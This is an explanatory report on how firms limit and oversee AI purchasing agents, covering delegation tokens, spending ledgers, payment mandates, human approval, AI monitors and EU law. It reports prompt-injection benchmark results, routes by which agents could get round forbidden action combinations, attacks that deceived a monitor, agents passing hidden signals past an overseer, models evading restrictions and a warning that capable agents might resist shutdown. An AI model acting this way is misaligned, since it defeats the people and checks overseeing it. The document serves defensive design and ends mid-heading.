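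A valid delegation token proves that someone with the manager's credentials authorised the agent, but not that the manager had the power to commit the firm. To address this gap, *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a company keep a record of who may act for it and within what limits, and that a program check the current version before each payment. For example, a finance director may approve payments of up to $100,000 but needs a second approver above $25,000. She may also let an agent pay approved cloud suppliers up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month. The paper does not measure how well the design works, and all five authors are executives of ChainIT, which sells this kind of system.

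### Scoped access tokens

OAuth lets a traveller give a calendar service access to her flight bookings without giving it her airline password. The airline issues an access token with a limited scope, such as reading bookings, and its server rejects attempts to change a flight with that token. Similarly, giving the purchasing agent a token that lets it read invoices but not accept offers would avoid the danger of lending it the finance director's login.

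Restrictions can disappear when one system passes them to another. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent work, gives the example of a user who lets an assistant send one summary to Alice. The system records this correctly but then issues a general credential for sending mail. The mail service accepts the credential as valid, so it would also deliver the summary to Bob. To prevent this, the credentials and checks must in practice allow only what the user approved.

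The firm could have the same problem if it approved a one-year renewal for at most $20,000 and the marketplace offered only a general permission to accept offers. The firm would then have to check the contract's price and length in its own gateway before the acceptance reached the marketplace.

A token can also grant only the permissions the agent's plan needs and still allow too much, because the plan itself is too intrusive. The purchasing agent could compare contracts on the firm's own computers or upload them to an outside analysis service. Uploading them requires permission to disclose the firm's prices. If both plans work equally well, the firm gains more by keeping the contracts on its own computers than by trimming the permissions for the upload.

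Zhou and Zhang also distinguish information that helps an agent use its authority from a decision that expands that authority. The assistant can get Alice's address from a trusted directory, but an instruction in a document to copy in Bob cannot make him an approved recipient. Similarly, the purchasing agent can get a price from a seller's web page, but nothing on that page can raise the firm's spending limit.

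### When one agent hands work to another

In a chain of agents, the last agent may do only what every grant in the chain allows. Blackburn and colleagues stress that its authority is never the union of the grants, because a union would let each new grant add powers.

Suppose the firm lets its purchasing agent spend up to $50,000 on design and office software until 31 December. The purchasing agent lets a second agent spend up to $5,000 of that, on design software only. The second agent then tries to give a third agent more authority than it has.

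| Grant | Products | Limit | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm to purchasing agent | Design and office software | $50,000 | 31 December |
| Purchasing agent to second agent | Design software | $5,000 | 31 December |
| Second agent to third agent, as written | Design and video software | $8,000 | 31 March |
| What the third agent may actually do | Design software | $5,000 | 31 December |

Muruaga expresses the rule for combining two grants as follows:

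S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

R stands for the resources an agent may use, A for the kinds of action it may take, and D for the classes of data it may handle. All three can only stay the same or shrink at each step. X lists the combinations of actions the agent may not perform. It is a union because each grant can add prohibitions but not remove them. The gateway does the calculation, so an agent cannot give itself a wider grant.

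Muruaga proves that the damage an agent can do, measured by the resources it can reach within its remaining risk budget, never increases along the chain. The proof assumes that whatever earlier agents have used counts against each later agent's budget. Spending limits must carry over in the same way. If the second agent has spent $3,000 of its $5,000 limit, the third must start with $2,000. If the third started with the full $5,000, the two could spend $8,000 between them.

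Some tokens enforce this narrowing themselves. The holder of a macaroon, for example, can add restrictions before passing it on but cannot remove any. The next agent therefore gets no more authority than the last one had, though it may still get more than its task needs. In some of the systems that Zhou and Zhang survey, an AI model chooses the scope, so the scope may be poorly chosen even when the token enforces it correctly.

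#### Keeping the chain in a live record

*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) describes a system that keeps delegations in a central record because a token's contents stay fixed after a server issues it. Before an agent can open a document, the system checks that an unbroken chain of valid delegations connects the agent to a person who may open that document. The agent must also have an active session in the part of the organisation that the document belongs to.

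Ibrahim and Li prove that the system grants an agent access only if all these conditions hold. They assume, among other things, that the system never confuses agents with people and never derives an agent's access from more rights than the person has. The protection also depends on every request passing through the check. The proof does not guarantee that each agent passed on less authority than it received, because the system's designer has to define what counts as "less", which varies by field.

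The checks were fast in tests by Ibrahim and Li, which used synthetic data modelled on Google Drive and Slack with up to about 786,000 recorded relations. The median check took less than 7 milliseconds even in the largest test. A few checks were much slower, so the average time was up to 2.2 times what it was without the agent rules. These delays would hardly matter to a purchasing agent, though real company data might produce different figures.

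### Conditions of time and place

A grant can depend on circumstances that the system checks each time the agent acts. Ibrahim and Li's examples include a delegation that expires after ten seconds and one that lets an agent read an employee's mailbox only inside the company network. A grant can also limit how many times agents may pass it on, or require approval from several people.

The firm of 100 people could let its agent accept offers only between nine and five on working days. The agent could still compare prices at night, but the manager would be at work whenever it bought something. This rule is crude and would occasionally make the firm miss a good offer, but it is easy to enforce and does not require the model to judge how serious a purchase is.

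Conditions on where an agent runs are less dependable if the system relies on the agent to report its own location. A trusted component has to supply that information.

### Spending limits that several agents share

South and colleagues advise against putting credit card details in an agent's instructions and asking it to keep to a budget. They prefer a service that stores the card securely and enforces the budget itself. This works for one agent making one purchase at a time, but several agents can exceed a shared budget even if each checks it.

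Suppose the firm has already spent $20,000 of its $50,000, and two sub-agents each want to commit $25,000:

1. The first sub-agent reads the total spent, which is $20,000. Its purchase would bring the total to $45,000, so it passes the check.
2. Before the first purchase appears in the record, the second sub-agent also reads $20,000, calculates $45,000 and passes.
3. Both accept their offers, and the firm has now committed $70,000.

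Neither sub-agent misread the limit or ignored it. The mistake lies in letting time pass between checking the total and changing it.

The remedy is to reserve the money before committing it. A single ledger checks the remaining amount and reserves the requested sum in one indivisible step. The first sub-agent requests $25,000 of the remaining $30,000, and the ledger reserves it. The second also requests $25,000, but the ledger rejects the request because only $5,000 is left. The result is the same if the requests arrive a millisecond apart, because the ledger handles them one after the other. Once the seller confirms the first purchase, the ledger records the reserved money as spent. If the purchase is not completed, the ledger releases the money.

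Blackburn and colleagues use the same method when an agent has $5,000 left in its monthly allowance and two requests to pay $4,000 from it arrive at the same moment. Their system must reserve the money before it issues the credential needed to pay.

The firm could instead give each sub-agent $15,000 of the remaining $30,000 in advance. This is safe without a shared ledger, but neither sub-agent could make a $25,000 purchase, even though the firm can afford one.

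#### When nobody knows whether an order went through

If a sub-agent sends an order and gets no reply, the seller may or may not have accepted it. Releasing the reserved $25,000 could let another agent spend it a second time, but holding it forever would block useful purchases. Zhou and Zhang recommend keeping the money reserved until the seller confirms what happened.

Ordinary programs handle a lost reply by sending the request again with the same identifier, so the seller can recognise a duplicate. An AI agent might instead split the order into two of $12,500 or buy from a reseller, and the seller's system would not recognise these as repeats. The firm's ledger therefore has to keep the first reservation in place while the agent looks for alternatives.

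### Approvals that work only once

A manager's approval of one purchase should not cover a different purchase an hour later. In Blackburn and colleagues' design, a program computes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the exact transaction, including the recipient, bank account, amount and expiry time. After the manager approves that transaction, the payment system computes the hash again from the payment instruction it has received and goes ahead only if the two hashes match.

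This protects against a common fraud in which someone changes a supplier's bank account after the company has approved the invoice. The new account produces a different hash, so the old approval no longer works. The credential that releases the payment works only once and expires within minutes. The approval doesn't change the agent's ordinary limits, so a manager who approves one $50,000 purchase has not authorized the agent to make another.

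Muruaga proposes a formula for deciding which acts require such an approval. It scores each act from 0 to 1 on how hard it is to reverse, how widely its effects could spread and how sensitive the data is, then takes a weighted sum of the three scores. With equal weights, a contract scoring 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 scores 0.5 overall, so the agent needs approval if the firm's threshold is 0.4. The formula applies the firm's priorities consistently, but the firm has to choose sensible weights.

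### Revocation

The simplest way to limit the damage from an old credential is to make it expire soon. To withdraw one earlier, the firm needs a service where sellers and gateways can check whether the credential is still valid.

Constant checking can be slow, so some systems rely on a recent copy of the revocation list. Suppose a seller downloads the list at 1:55 and may use it for 15 minutes. If the manager revokes the agent's credential at 2:00, an order the agent places at 2:08 will still pass because the seller's copy is only 13 minutes old. After 2:10 the seller must download a new copy, which shows the revocation. Blackburn and colleagues would accept this delay for small, routine payments but require a live check for payments that are large, irreversible or to a new recipient.

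Revocation should also reach the agents further down the chain. In Ibrahim and Li's system, removing the purchasing agent's authority breaks the chain to every sub-agent that depended on it, and those sub-agents fail the next check. A sub-agent that also works for another department may have a second, independent chain of authority. Zhou and Zhang describe VERA, a system that withdraws one link and lets such an agent keep working as long as another valid chain remains.

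Revoking an agent's permissions can stop it from opening files in future, but cannot erase a copy it has already made or undo an order it has already placed. Nobody can recall a confidential price once the agent has emailed it to a supplier. The firm should therefore set limits on the assumption that revocation may come too late.

### Logs

Muruaga's gateway records each act before allowing it, and blocks the act if it cannot write the record. Each entry contains a hash of the previous one, so the hashes no longer match if someone later changes or removes an entry in the middle. Deleting the most recent entries causes no mismatch, so the firm also needs to store the latest hash somewhere else at regular intervals.

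*Accountable partial understanding* recommends that when one agent delegates work to another, the log record what was authorised, under what conditions and who remained accountable at each step, in a form that a human can interpret. An entry such as "Design software only, $5,000, no further delegation" would help the firm reconstruct a mistaken purchase, while a list of agent names and times would not.

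A gateway's log is also better evidence than an agent's own explanation, like the one in the PocketOS case, because the model does not write the log. But even a perfect log shows only which rule allowed an act, not whether the firm wanted it.

### A signed payment mandate, step by step

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, launched in September 2025, combines several of these mechanisms. In the protocol, a "mandate" is a signed data file that records what a user has authorised. This is narrower than everything a firm has asked its agent to do. Blackburn and colleagues list the protocol's main features as signed mandates, a hash that ties them to the transaction's contents, proof that the presenter holds the right cryptographic key, and receipts.

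If the manager will be away when the agent buys, the process works roughly as follows:

1. She tells the agent to renew 100 design licences for at most $20,000 by Friday. The software turns this into structured terms and shows them to her.
2. She signs the terms with a key on her device. Google's launch version calls the result an intent mandate.
3. The agent finds an offer, and the seller sends back a signed basket with the products and the price.
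4. The agent compares the basket with the manager's terms and produces a second mandate for that particular basket (a cart mandate, in the launch version). A hash ties the mandate to the basket's contents.
5. The parties to the payment check the signatures, the key and the hash. If these are in order, the payment goes ahead.
6. The agent receives a receipt, which the firm can keep with the mandates.

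If the manager is present, she can approve the finished basket herself, and there is less doubt about what she agreed to.

#### What the mandate proves in a dispute

If the agent bought the licences for $24,000, the signed terms show that the price exceeded the limit. If the seller delivers 80 licences, the firm can use the basket to prove that the seller offered 100. If the manager denies giving any instruction, her signature is strong evidence that someone with access to her key gave one.

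The files prove much less about what she meant. A three-year contract for a total of $18,000 would satisfy her terms, because she did not specify a length. The mandate also cannot prove that the agent chose the best offer or that she had authority to spend the firm's money.

A valid mandate can also cause problems if the agent, or someone who has copied the mandate, presents it twice. Blackburn and colleagues cite work by Lan and others that adds a single-use check to Google's protocol and ties each mandate more closely to the context in which the agent uses it. These additions are meant to prevent reuse when many requests arrive at once.

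#### OpenAI with Stripe, and Visa

The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, standardises how an agent completes a checkout with a seller. The agent can pay with a Stripe token, so it never needs the customer's card number. The token works only with a particular seller, up to a set amount and for a limited time. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets merchants authenticate an agent, which helps them distinguish it from an unknown bot.

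The three schemes overlap, but Google's provides the fullest record of what the user authorised, OpenAI and Stripe's covers the purchase itself, and Visa's helps the shop decide whether to let the agent in. A shop could in principle use all three. Only a scheme that records the user's terms could help with the firm's worry about three-year contracts, and only if those terms mention contract length.

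### Amounts are easier to limit than purposes

All these mechanisms work best when a program can compare the agent's request with something definite, such as a sum, a date or a list of sellers. South and colleagues distinguish resource scoping, which limits the files, tools and services an agent can use, from task scoping, which limits what it may use them for. They recommend resource scoping as the foundation because resources are discrete and a conventional program can enforce limits on them. Once an agent has access to a folder, however, a program cannot easily determine whether the agent is using it to find the "best terms".

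A firm can replace a purpose with more definite rules. South and colleagues suggest that an AI model draft such rules from a plain-language instruction and the user correct them. If the manager writes "avoid long commitments", the model might propose a maximum of 12 months, which the gateway can enforce. This limit would settle the question about the three-year contract, but it would not help with a one-year contract that renews automatically unless the firm gives six months' notice, because nobody wrote a rule about notice.

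#### Testing whether an act fits the task

Muruaga tested a similar approach on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in office work, banking, travel and workplace chat. At the start of a session, the user declares the task along with the resources and kinds of action it should involve, and the gateway rejects anything else. Muruaga inserted the attacker's command directly after the model's first legitimate action, so the result did not depend on whether the model would have resisted the attack.

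The gateway reduced the success rate of destructive attacks, such as those that deleted files, from 38.6% to 4.0%. For attacks that manipulated records, such as calendars and scheduled payments, the rate fell from 90.5% to 12.1%. Across all types, 18 of 609 attacks still succeeded with the gateway in place. In 14 of these, the attacker's act was of the same general kind as the user's task, so the gateway could not distinguish them. Similarly, a gateway that checked only the kind of action would not distinguish accepting a one-year contract from accepting a three-year one.

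The protection also blocked legitimate work. The share of user tasks that the agent completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when the gateway refused every act that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when the test simulated a person approving such acts. In banking, where the tasks were closest to the purchasing agent's, completion fell from 68.8% to 50.0% without approvals and to 58.8% with them. A firm might accept that loss of completed tasks for an agent that makes payments but not for one that only compares prices.

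### Permitted acts that are harmful together

The purchasing agent may need to read a file that gives the highest price the firm would pay, and it has to email sellers. Each act is harmless by itself, but if the agent puts the figure in an email, the firm loses its bargaining position. A system that checks each request separately would allow both the reading and the email.

Muruaga's gateway keeps a history of the session and refuses an act that would complete a forbidden combination. Muruaga proves that no series of permitted acts can then produce a prohibited outcome, on three assumptions:

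- every prohibited outcome requires at least one pair of actions on the forbidden list
- the gateway checks requests one at a time
- the list does not change during the session.

The guarantee holds because the agent would have to perform both acts in a listed pair to produce the outcome, and the gateway would refuse the second. It therefore fails if the list omits a pair that could produce the outcome.

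#### How much depends on the list

In Muruaga's own tests on a benchmark called InjecAgent, the gateway blocked all 544 attempts to steal data when the list was complete. After Muruaga removed one pair from the list, 39.9% of the attempts succeeded. Even with the complete list, 60.4% of attacks that needed only one harmful act succeeded. To stop those attacks, a system would have to examine details such as the recipient of a payment.

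The labels on tools matter too. In another benchmark, 60 of 200 stealthy attacks got through because the test classified two tools that export data as tools that only write it. Zhou and Zhang warn that a tool can also start forwarding data to an outside service without a change of name, so a firm has to keep the labels up to date.

An agent can also avoid a forbidden pair indirectly, for example by copying the price into a shared document and sending it to a colleague who deals with sellers. Muruaga blocks some of these routes by listing longer sequences. But the gateway keeps its history only until the session ends, so an agent could read the file on Monday and email the seller on Tuesday. This is a serious gap for a purchasing agent that negotiates over several weeks.

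A ban on emailing a seller after reading the price file might also stop the agent from negotiating at all. Muruaga lets the user's declared task lift the ban on a particular pair of actions, but the proof then covers only the remaining bans. The firm could instead give the agent a target price and keep the maximum price in a file the agent cannot open.

These results come from one author's tests of their own system, although the code and data are public. The tests covered particular attacks and do not establish how the gateway would perform against every attacker. The gateway and Progent, another system that controls agents' tool calls, both blocked every attack in the domains tested and completed a similar share of users' tasks. This suggests that external checks are useful in general, not only in Muruaga's design. Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle, since 99% of Muruaga's checks took no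 more than 0.24 milliseconds on an otherwise idle computer.

### The state of standards

NIST, the US government's standards institute, has settled guidance for only part of this problem. Its digital identity guidelines of July 2025 cover how systems authenticate people, and Blackburn and colleagues rely on them to specify how a manager should prove her identity before approving a payment. In February 2026 NIST's cybersecurity centre published a concept paper, which sets no requirements, to seek comments on a possible project on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents.

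Industry standards have gone further, but they mostly cover broad permissions. The Model Context Protocol, which connects AI models to tools and data, uses a version of OAuth for authorisation. Zhou and Zhang note that this protocol and Agent2Agent, which connects agents to one another, standardise how systems authenticate each other and express broad permissions. Finer controls, such as permission for a single operation, still depend on separate systems. A firm that wants its agents to share a $50,000 limit safely therefore cannot assume that a product has a reservation ledger just because it supports these standards.

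## How much to delegate, and when a human must approve

A gateway can reject a $60,000 order, but it cannot be used to determine whether the manager would accept a three-year contract. The firm can leave that judgement to the agent or to a person. The agent would save little work if a person made every judgement, so the firm needs a way to decide which acts the agent should refer to a person.

### Approval, monitoring and review

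When an act needs prior approval, the agent waits until a person agrees. This can prevent an error if the person notices it, but it causes the most delay. Approval also changes the agent's legal position, because a manager who knowingly approves a purchase outside the original mandate gives the agent actual authority to make it.

With monitoring, a person watches the agent work and can stop it. This suits a negotiation that lasts several days, because the person can step in before anyone accepts an offer, but it is useless when acceptance takes less than a second.

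With review afterwards, a person reads a record of what the agent did. The manager might discover that the agent keeps choosing long contracts, but she can undo only what is reversible. If she does nothing after reading that the agent exceeded its authority, she also risks ratifying the contract.

### A scale of autonomy

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) to guide organisations that use AI agents. The framework includes a four-level scale that draws on work by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University.

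| Level | What the person does | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Reviews and approves every action | The manager approves each email and each order |
| Agent and human collaborate | Approves significant steps, and can pause the agent or take over at any time | The agent compares offers alone but needs approval before any payment |
| Agent operates, human approves | Approves only critical steps, or steps in after a failure | The agent buys alone up to a set amount and asks above it |
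| Agent operates, human observes | Approves nothing, but may audit the work later | The agent buys within its limits and the manager reads a report |

IMDA treats an agent's autonomy separately from which systems it can reach and what it can do in them. An agent that works entirely on its own but can only read price lists is less dangerous than one that often asks for approval but can pay from the firm's bank account.

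*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if a person's approvals are a formality, the agent has a higher level of autonomy than the firm's policy states. A manager who approves every request without reading it is only observing, even if the settings require approval.

### A rule for asking

A firm can compare the cost of asking a human to approve an act with the loss that asking would prevent. Let p be the chance that the act is wrong, L the loss if it is, r the share of wrong acts that the reviewer catches, and c the cost of asking, including the delay.

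If the agent acts without asking, the expected loss is p × L. If it asks, the firm pays c, and the reviewer still misses a share (1 − r) of the errors, so the expected cost is c + (1 − r) × p × L. Asking is therefore cheaper when

r × p × L > c

Suppose the agent is wrong 1% of the time, each mistake wastes the whole price, and asking a reviewer who catches every error costs $20. The expected loss without review is $480 on a $48,000 contract and $0.30 on a $30 order, so the agent should ask about the contract but not the order. The break-even price is $2,000.

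L is often less than the price. If the firm can cancel the $48,000 contract free of charge within 30 days, and someone will read the agent's report by then, the firm loses little more from a mistake than the time it takes to cancel. Reviewers also sometimes reject good purchases, and the firm should include that in c.

#### When the error rate is unknown

A firm with a new agent does not know the agent's error rate, p, but it can calculate how high p must be for human approval to be worth the cost. That threshold is about 0.042%, or one error in 2,400 acts, for the $48,000 contract, and 67% for the $30 order. The firm can decide both cases without a good estimate of p, because few agents are reliable enough to skip approval for the contract or unreliable enough to need it for the order.

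If an agent makes no mistakes, a firm can soon stop requiring human approval for medium-sized orders, but should keep requiring it for large contracts for much longer. Requiring approval for a $500 order is worthwhile only if the agent is wrong more than 4% of the time. About 75 correct purchases in a row would be good evidence that it is not, because an agent with a 4% error rate would have such a run only about 5% of the time. Equally good evidence for the $48,000 contract would take about 7,200 correct purchases in a row.

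*When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that users accept less frequent confirmation when an agent is accurate, which fits the rule.

#### When the reviewer misses errors

If the manager catches only one error in five, approval of the $48,000 contract is worth $96 on average, which still exceeds the $20 cost. However, $384 of the expected loss remains, and the break-even point rises from $2,000 to $10,000. By this arithmetic, a firm with a careless reviewer should ask for approval less often, but that does not make the unreviewed orders any safer. The firm needs a better reviewer or a control that does not depend on one, such as a spending cap.

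#### When the loss is irreversible or falls on others

The rule uses averages, which is reasonable for losses the firm can absorb. An average is a poor guide to a loss that would close the firm, because later savings cannot make up for it. The agent should refer acts that risk such a loss to a human, even when p is tiny.

A firm that counts only its own losses will also ask for human approval too rarely when mistakes would harm others. If the agent emails a customer's medical file to the wrong supplier, the firm may lose nothing while the customer permanently loses her privacy. L should include her loss, but firms do not always have a reason to include it, which is a good argument for laws that require human oversight of decisions about people.

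### Why approval does not scale

If the firm's agents perform 1,000 acts a day and a person spends two minutes reviewing each, the work takes about 33 hours, more than four people can do in an eight-hour day. At five seconds each, the reviews take about 83 minutes, but nobody can read a contract in five seconds. IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of every agent's work is impractical at scale.

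Watching an agent instead of approving each step does not necessarily save time. In a study in *When Should Users Check?*, six of eight participants said that being able to take over an agent's screen still left them unsure when to look. One of them said they would rather do the task themselves than check every step.

### How many errors reviewers catch

The largest set of figures comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which by default used to ask users to approve its actions one by one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone does not prove that users are careless.

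Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During each tester's coding session, a research company replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

These figures probably understate how careful people are with their own work. The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, so a bad command would have done them little harm. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing manual approval with its own AI monitor. Low stakes are a weaker explanation for the drop from 17% to 5%, because the testers had just as little to lose at the start of a session.

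In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) found much better results among people from outside the software industry. Participants supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the day's goals and seven went beyond them. People who judged each action separately blocked 59.6% of those seven. They saw only 18 requests, written in plain language with the amount or recipient included, while Anthropic's testers saw computer commands.

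Yan's participants also judged milder acts. Of the 34 people who decided on every action, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, 12 let it add $12 of travel insurance and 11 let it buy a $25 lounge pass. None of these was part of the assigned task, but a traveller who approved the insurance may simply have wanted it, so Yan's figure measures how often people hold an agent to its original task rather than how often they prevent harm.

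#### More requests can mean less protection

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that because human reviewers get tired, the safest policy is to refer only some acts to them. The figures from Anthropic's experiment can illustrate this.

Suppose a larger company's agents make 100 purchases a day, ten at $48,000 and 90 at $30, and 1% of them are wrong. If the agents refer only the ten large contracts and the reviewer catches 17% of errors, approval prevents an average loss of $816 a day. If they refer all 100 in random order, and the reviewer catches 17% of errors in the first 50 and 5% in the rest, the average loss prevented falls to about $531 a day. The extra 90 requests also cost $1,800.

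#### What experienced users do

People tend to stop approving each act as they get used to an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each act to actively monitoring the agent.

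Fatigue may be part of the reason too. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect tiredness and pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the system had approved the agent's actions automatically, and some users had chosen this setting to avoid hundreds of approval requests per session. In 31, including some of those 80, the approval request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. These reports don't show how often review fails, because people don't report the sessions that went well.

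### Asking better questions

Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of requests to take a single action. Plans probably contain more to disagree with, but they are also easier to judge. A manager can decide whether she wants "one year at $20,000, with no automatic renewal" more easily than she can evaluate a series of emails and clicks.

An agent may depart from a plan after a human has approved it. Tying each approval to one exact transaction prevents this. Blycha and colleagues would also record each approval under the reviewer's name. If an agent sent a flood of requests, they would narrow what it may do or require a second approver.

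Another way to reduce approval requests is to let an agent work freely in a sandbox, a closed environment where it cannot affect anything outside. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an Anthropic figure that this cut Claude Code's requests by 84%. It works only if the sandbox is set up correctly, and it is of limited use to a purchasing agent, which must deal with outside sellers.

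A firm can also measure r instead of guessing it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends showing reviewers test proposals that contain a material error, and blocking those proposals before they take effect. If the manager approves 15 of 20 such proposals, she probably catches about a quarter of real errors of that kind. How quickly she answers and what share of proposals she rejects or edits are further evidence.

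### Do the usual answers to agency problems fail?

Employers have long faced what economists call the principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting one person to act in another's interest. To address it, they offer incentives, monitor the work and punish misconduct. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) argues that these methods might not work for AI agents because they were developed for human agents.

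#### Incentives

A human buyer who earns a share of the savings has a reason to bargain harder. AI agents don't value money by default, so a bonus would not motivate them. A developer might be able to build an agent that cared about its own funds, but Kolt warns that its interests could then conflict with the user's. He adds that incentives often target the wrong problem, because AI agents tend to fail through incompetence rather than disloyalty.

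Kolt is right that a firm cannot pay its agent to do better, but developers can shape an agent's behaviour through rewards and penalties in training, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. This gives the user little direct control, because the developer decides what to reward.

Incompetence explains an order for 1,000 seats that should have been 100, but it explains less well why some models tried to get around restrictions they had just encountered. That behaviour is closer to the disobedience that agency law already addresses, even if the model had no selfish motive.

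#### Monitoring

Kolt expects capable agents to be costly to monitor because they will be fast and numerous. Some of their work, such as running an online shop, is hard to evaluate, and their actions may be unpredictable. He also cites Crootof, Kaminski and Price, who consider it circular to rely on people to check systems that are supposed to outperform them.

The results from Anthropic's testers support him about human reviewers. But software can check a price against a limit however fast the agent acts. Monitoring is expensive mainly when someone must judge the quality of an act, as with the choice between one year and three.

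Kolt also observes that monitoring identifies problems without preventing them. That is true of a report the manager reads after an order has gone out, but a gateway that checks each order before it reaches the seller can stop a bad one.

#### Enforcement

Fines and disgrace do not deter software as they might a human agent. Kolt adds that switching off an AI agent may be expensive if the firm depends on it, and that a sufficiently capable agent might resist being switched off.

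Blycha and colleagues reply that revocation can work without the agent's cooperation, because participating sellers would refuse the agent's orders once they received the revocation. They propose narrowing the agent's scope instead when stopping it completely would be too disruptive.

Punishment can still influence the companies that build and use agents. Kolt cites an argument by Jacob and Shapira that developers may care a great deal about their reputations and could train their agents accordingly. Kolt's claim that human oversight alone is inadequate is well supported. His doubts about enforcement are much stronger for laws that try to punish the software than for laws that hold companies responsible.

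### Rules, sampling and AI monitors

#### Rules written in advance

A manager who cannot review each purchase can decide in advance which ones to allow. This lets one person control far more actions than she could approve individually. Blycha and colleagues call such decisions "judgment written in advance" and compare them to an investor setting the prices at which she will buy and sell shares.

Rules constrain only the behavior their drafters anticipated. Blycha and colleagues apply this point to Kolt's example of an agent that runs an online business profitably by dubious means. A cap on each transaction and a list of approved trading partners would not stop the agent from misleading customers about prices.

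People are also reluctant to commit to a rule in advance. Yan had some participants choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of act, such as spending money or deleting something, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When overreaching acts later came to them for approval under these rules, they approved two-thirds of them. In total they blocked 97 of 245 overreaching acts, or about 40%, fewer than participants who decided on every act without rules.

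The rules reduced requests from 18 to about 11, but did not reliably save time after counting the time spent writing them. After random assignment had ended, Yan recruited some of the participants who wrote rules, so the comparison is not fully randomized. The study lasted about 11 minutes, and a company that drafts its rules carefully and revises them after mistakes may do better.

#### Sampling

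Reviewing a random sample takes much less time than approving every act. If a person checks 50 of 1,000 acts a day at two minutes each, the work takes 100 minutes. If 1% of the acts are wrong, the sample has a 40% chance of including at least one error on a given day and a 92% chance over five days, so the firm would soon learn that something was wrong.

Sampling does little about individual errors, because it misses about 95% of them and finds the rest only after they have taken effect. It suits small, frequent purchases, where the firm mainly wants to know whether p is rising. The firm should check every large contract.

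#### AI monitors

A second AI system can check each action before it happens. Anthropic's monitor blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in its experiment but, as Willison notes, missed the other 11%. Its performance did not decline as sessions grew longer. In separate tests, the safety company Apollo Research attacked the monitor with commands designed to deceive it, and Anthropic reduced the share it missed from 12% to 7%.

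A cheap monitor can be worth using even when human review is not. The $30 order has an expected loss of $0.30, so a monitor that catches 89% of errors saves money if each check costs less than about $0.27.

A tired person adds little to a good monitor. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers rejected only six commands that the monitor allowed, so the testers and the monitor together would have caught 89.6% of the dangerous commands. But a clearly dangerous command is dangerous no matter who reviews it. A person's approval is most valuable when the answer depends on that person's wishes. For example, only the manager knows whether she wants to be free to leave after a year.

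When a monitor refers an action to a person, its effectiveness depends on that person's decision. Yan tested this with an AI model that allowed eight of the 18 actions and referred the other ten to the participants. Those ten included all seven overreaching actions, but the participants approved the overreaching actions 46% of the time.

Kolt warns that AI monitors are open to the same risks as the agents they check, and that a failure could do more damage if people had come to trust the monitoring. Blycha and colleagues cite research in which models recognised their own writing and rated it more highly than that of other models, so a firm should hesitate to let a model supervise a copy of itself. Blycha and colleagues also cite experiments in which agents sent each other hidden signals that an overseer did not notice. These weaknesses do less damage if, as in their architecture, a learning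 monitor can only make a verdict stricter.

#### What the firm of 100 people could delegate

The purchasing agent could make purchases of up to $2,000 without approval, within a monthly cap, with an AI monitor and a weekly sample as checks. This assumes the firm has no evidence of an error rate well above 1%. The agent would ask the manager before signing anything that exceeds $2,000, lasts more than a year or is hard to reverse, and would present the sum, length and exit terms together. With a few requests a week, the manager would have time to read them. Anthropic likewise advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even when its monitor is on.

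### What the law requires

#### The EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limitations, guard against relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. The list of high-risk uses includes employment, education and access to essential services. The article would therefore cover an agent that ranks the firm's job applicants, but not the purchasing agent, because buying software licences is not on the list.

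These duties do not yet apply, because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them from their original date of 2 August 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as one for ranking applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The amendment also lets the European Commission limit article 14 for some products whose own safety laws already give equivalent protection.

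#### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions necessary for a contract, authorised by legislation or made with the person's explicit consent. If the exception is based on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

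Article 22 of the GDPR protects individuals, so a person could use it to complain that an AI agent had refused them a loan, but a software company could not use it to complain that an agent had rejected its offer. Regulators' guidance treats human involvement as real only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the result, so a decision still falls under the article if a clerk approves every refusal without reading it.

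#### Singapore's guidance

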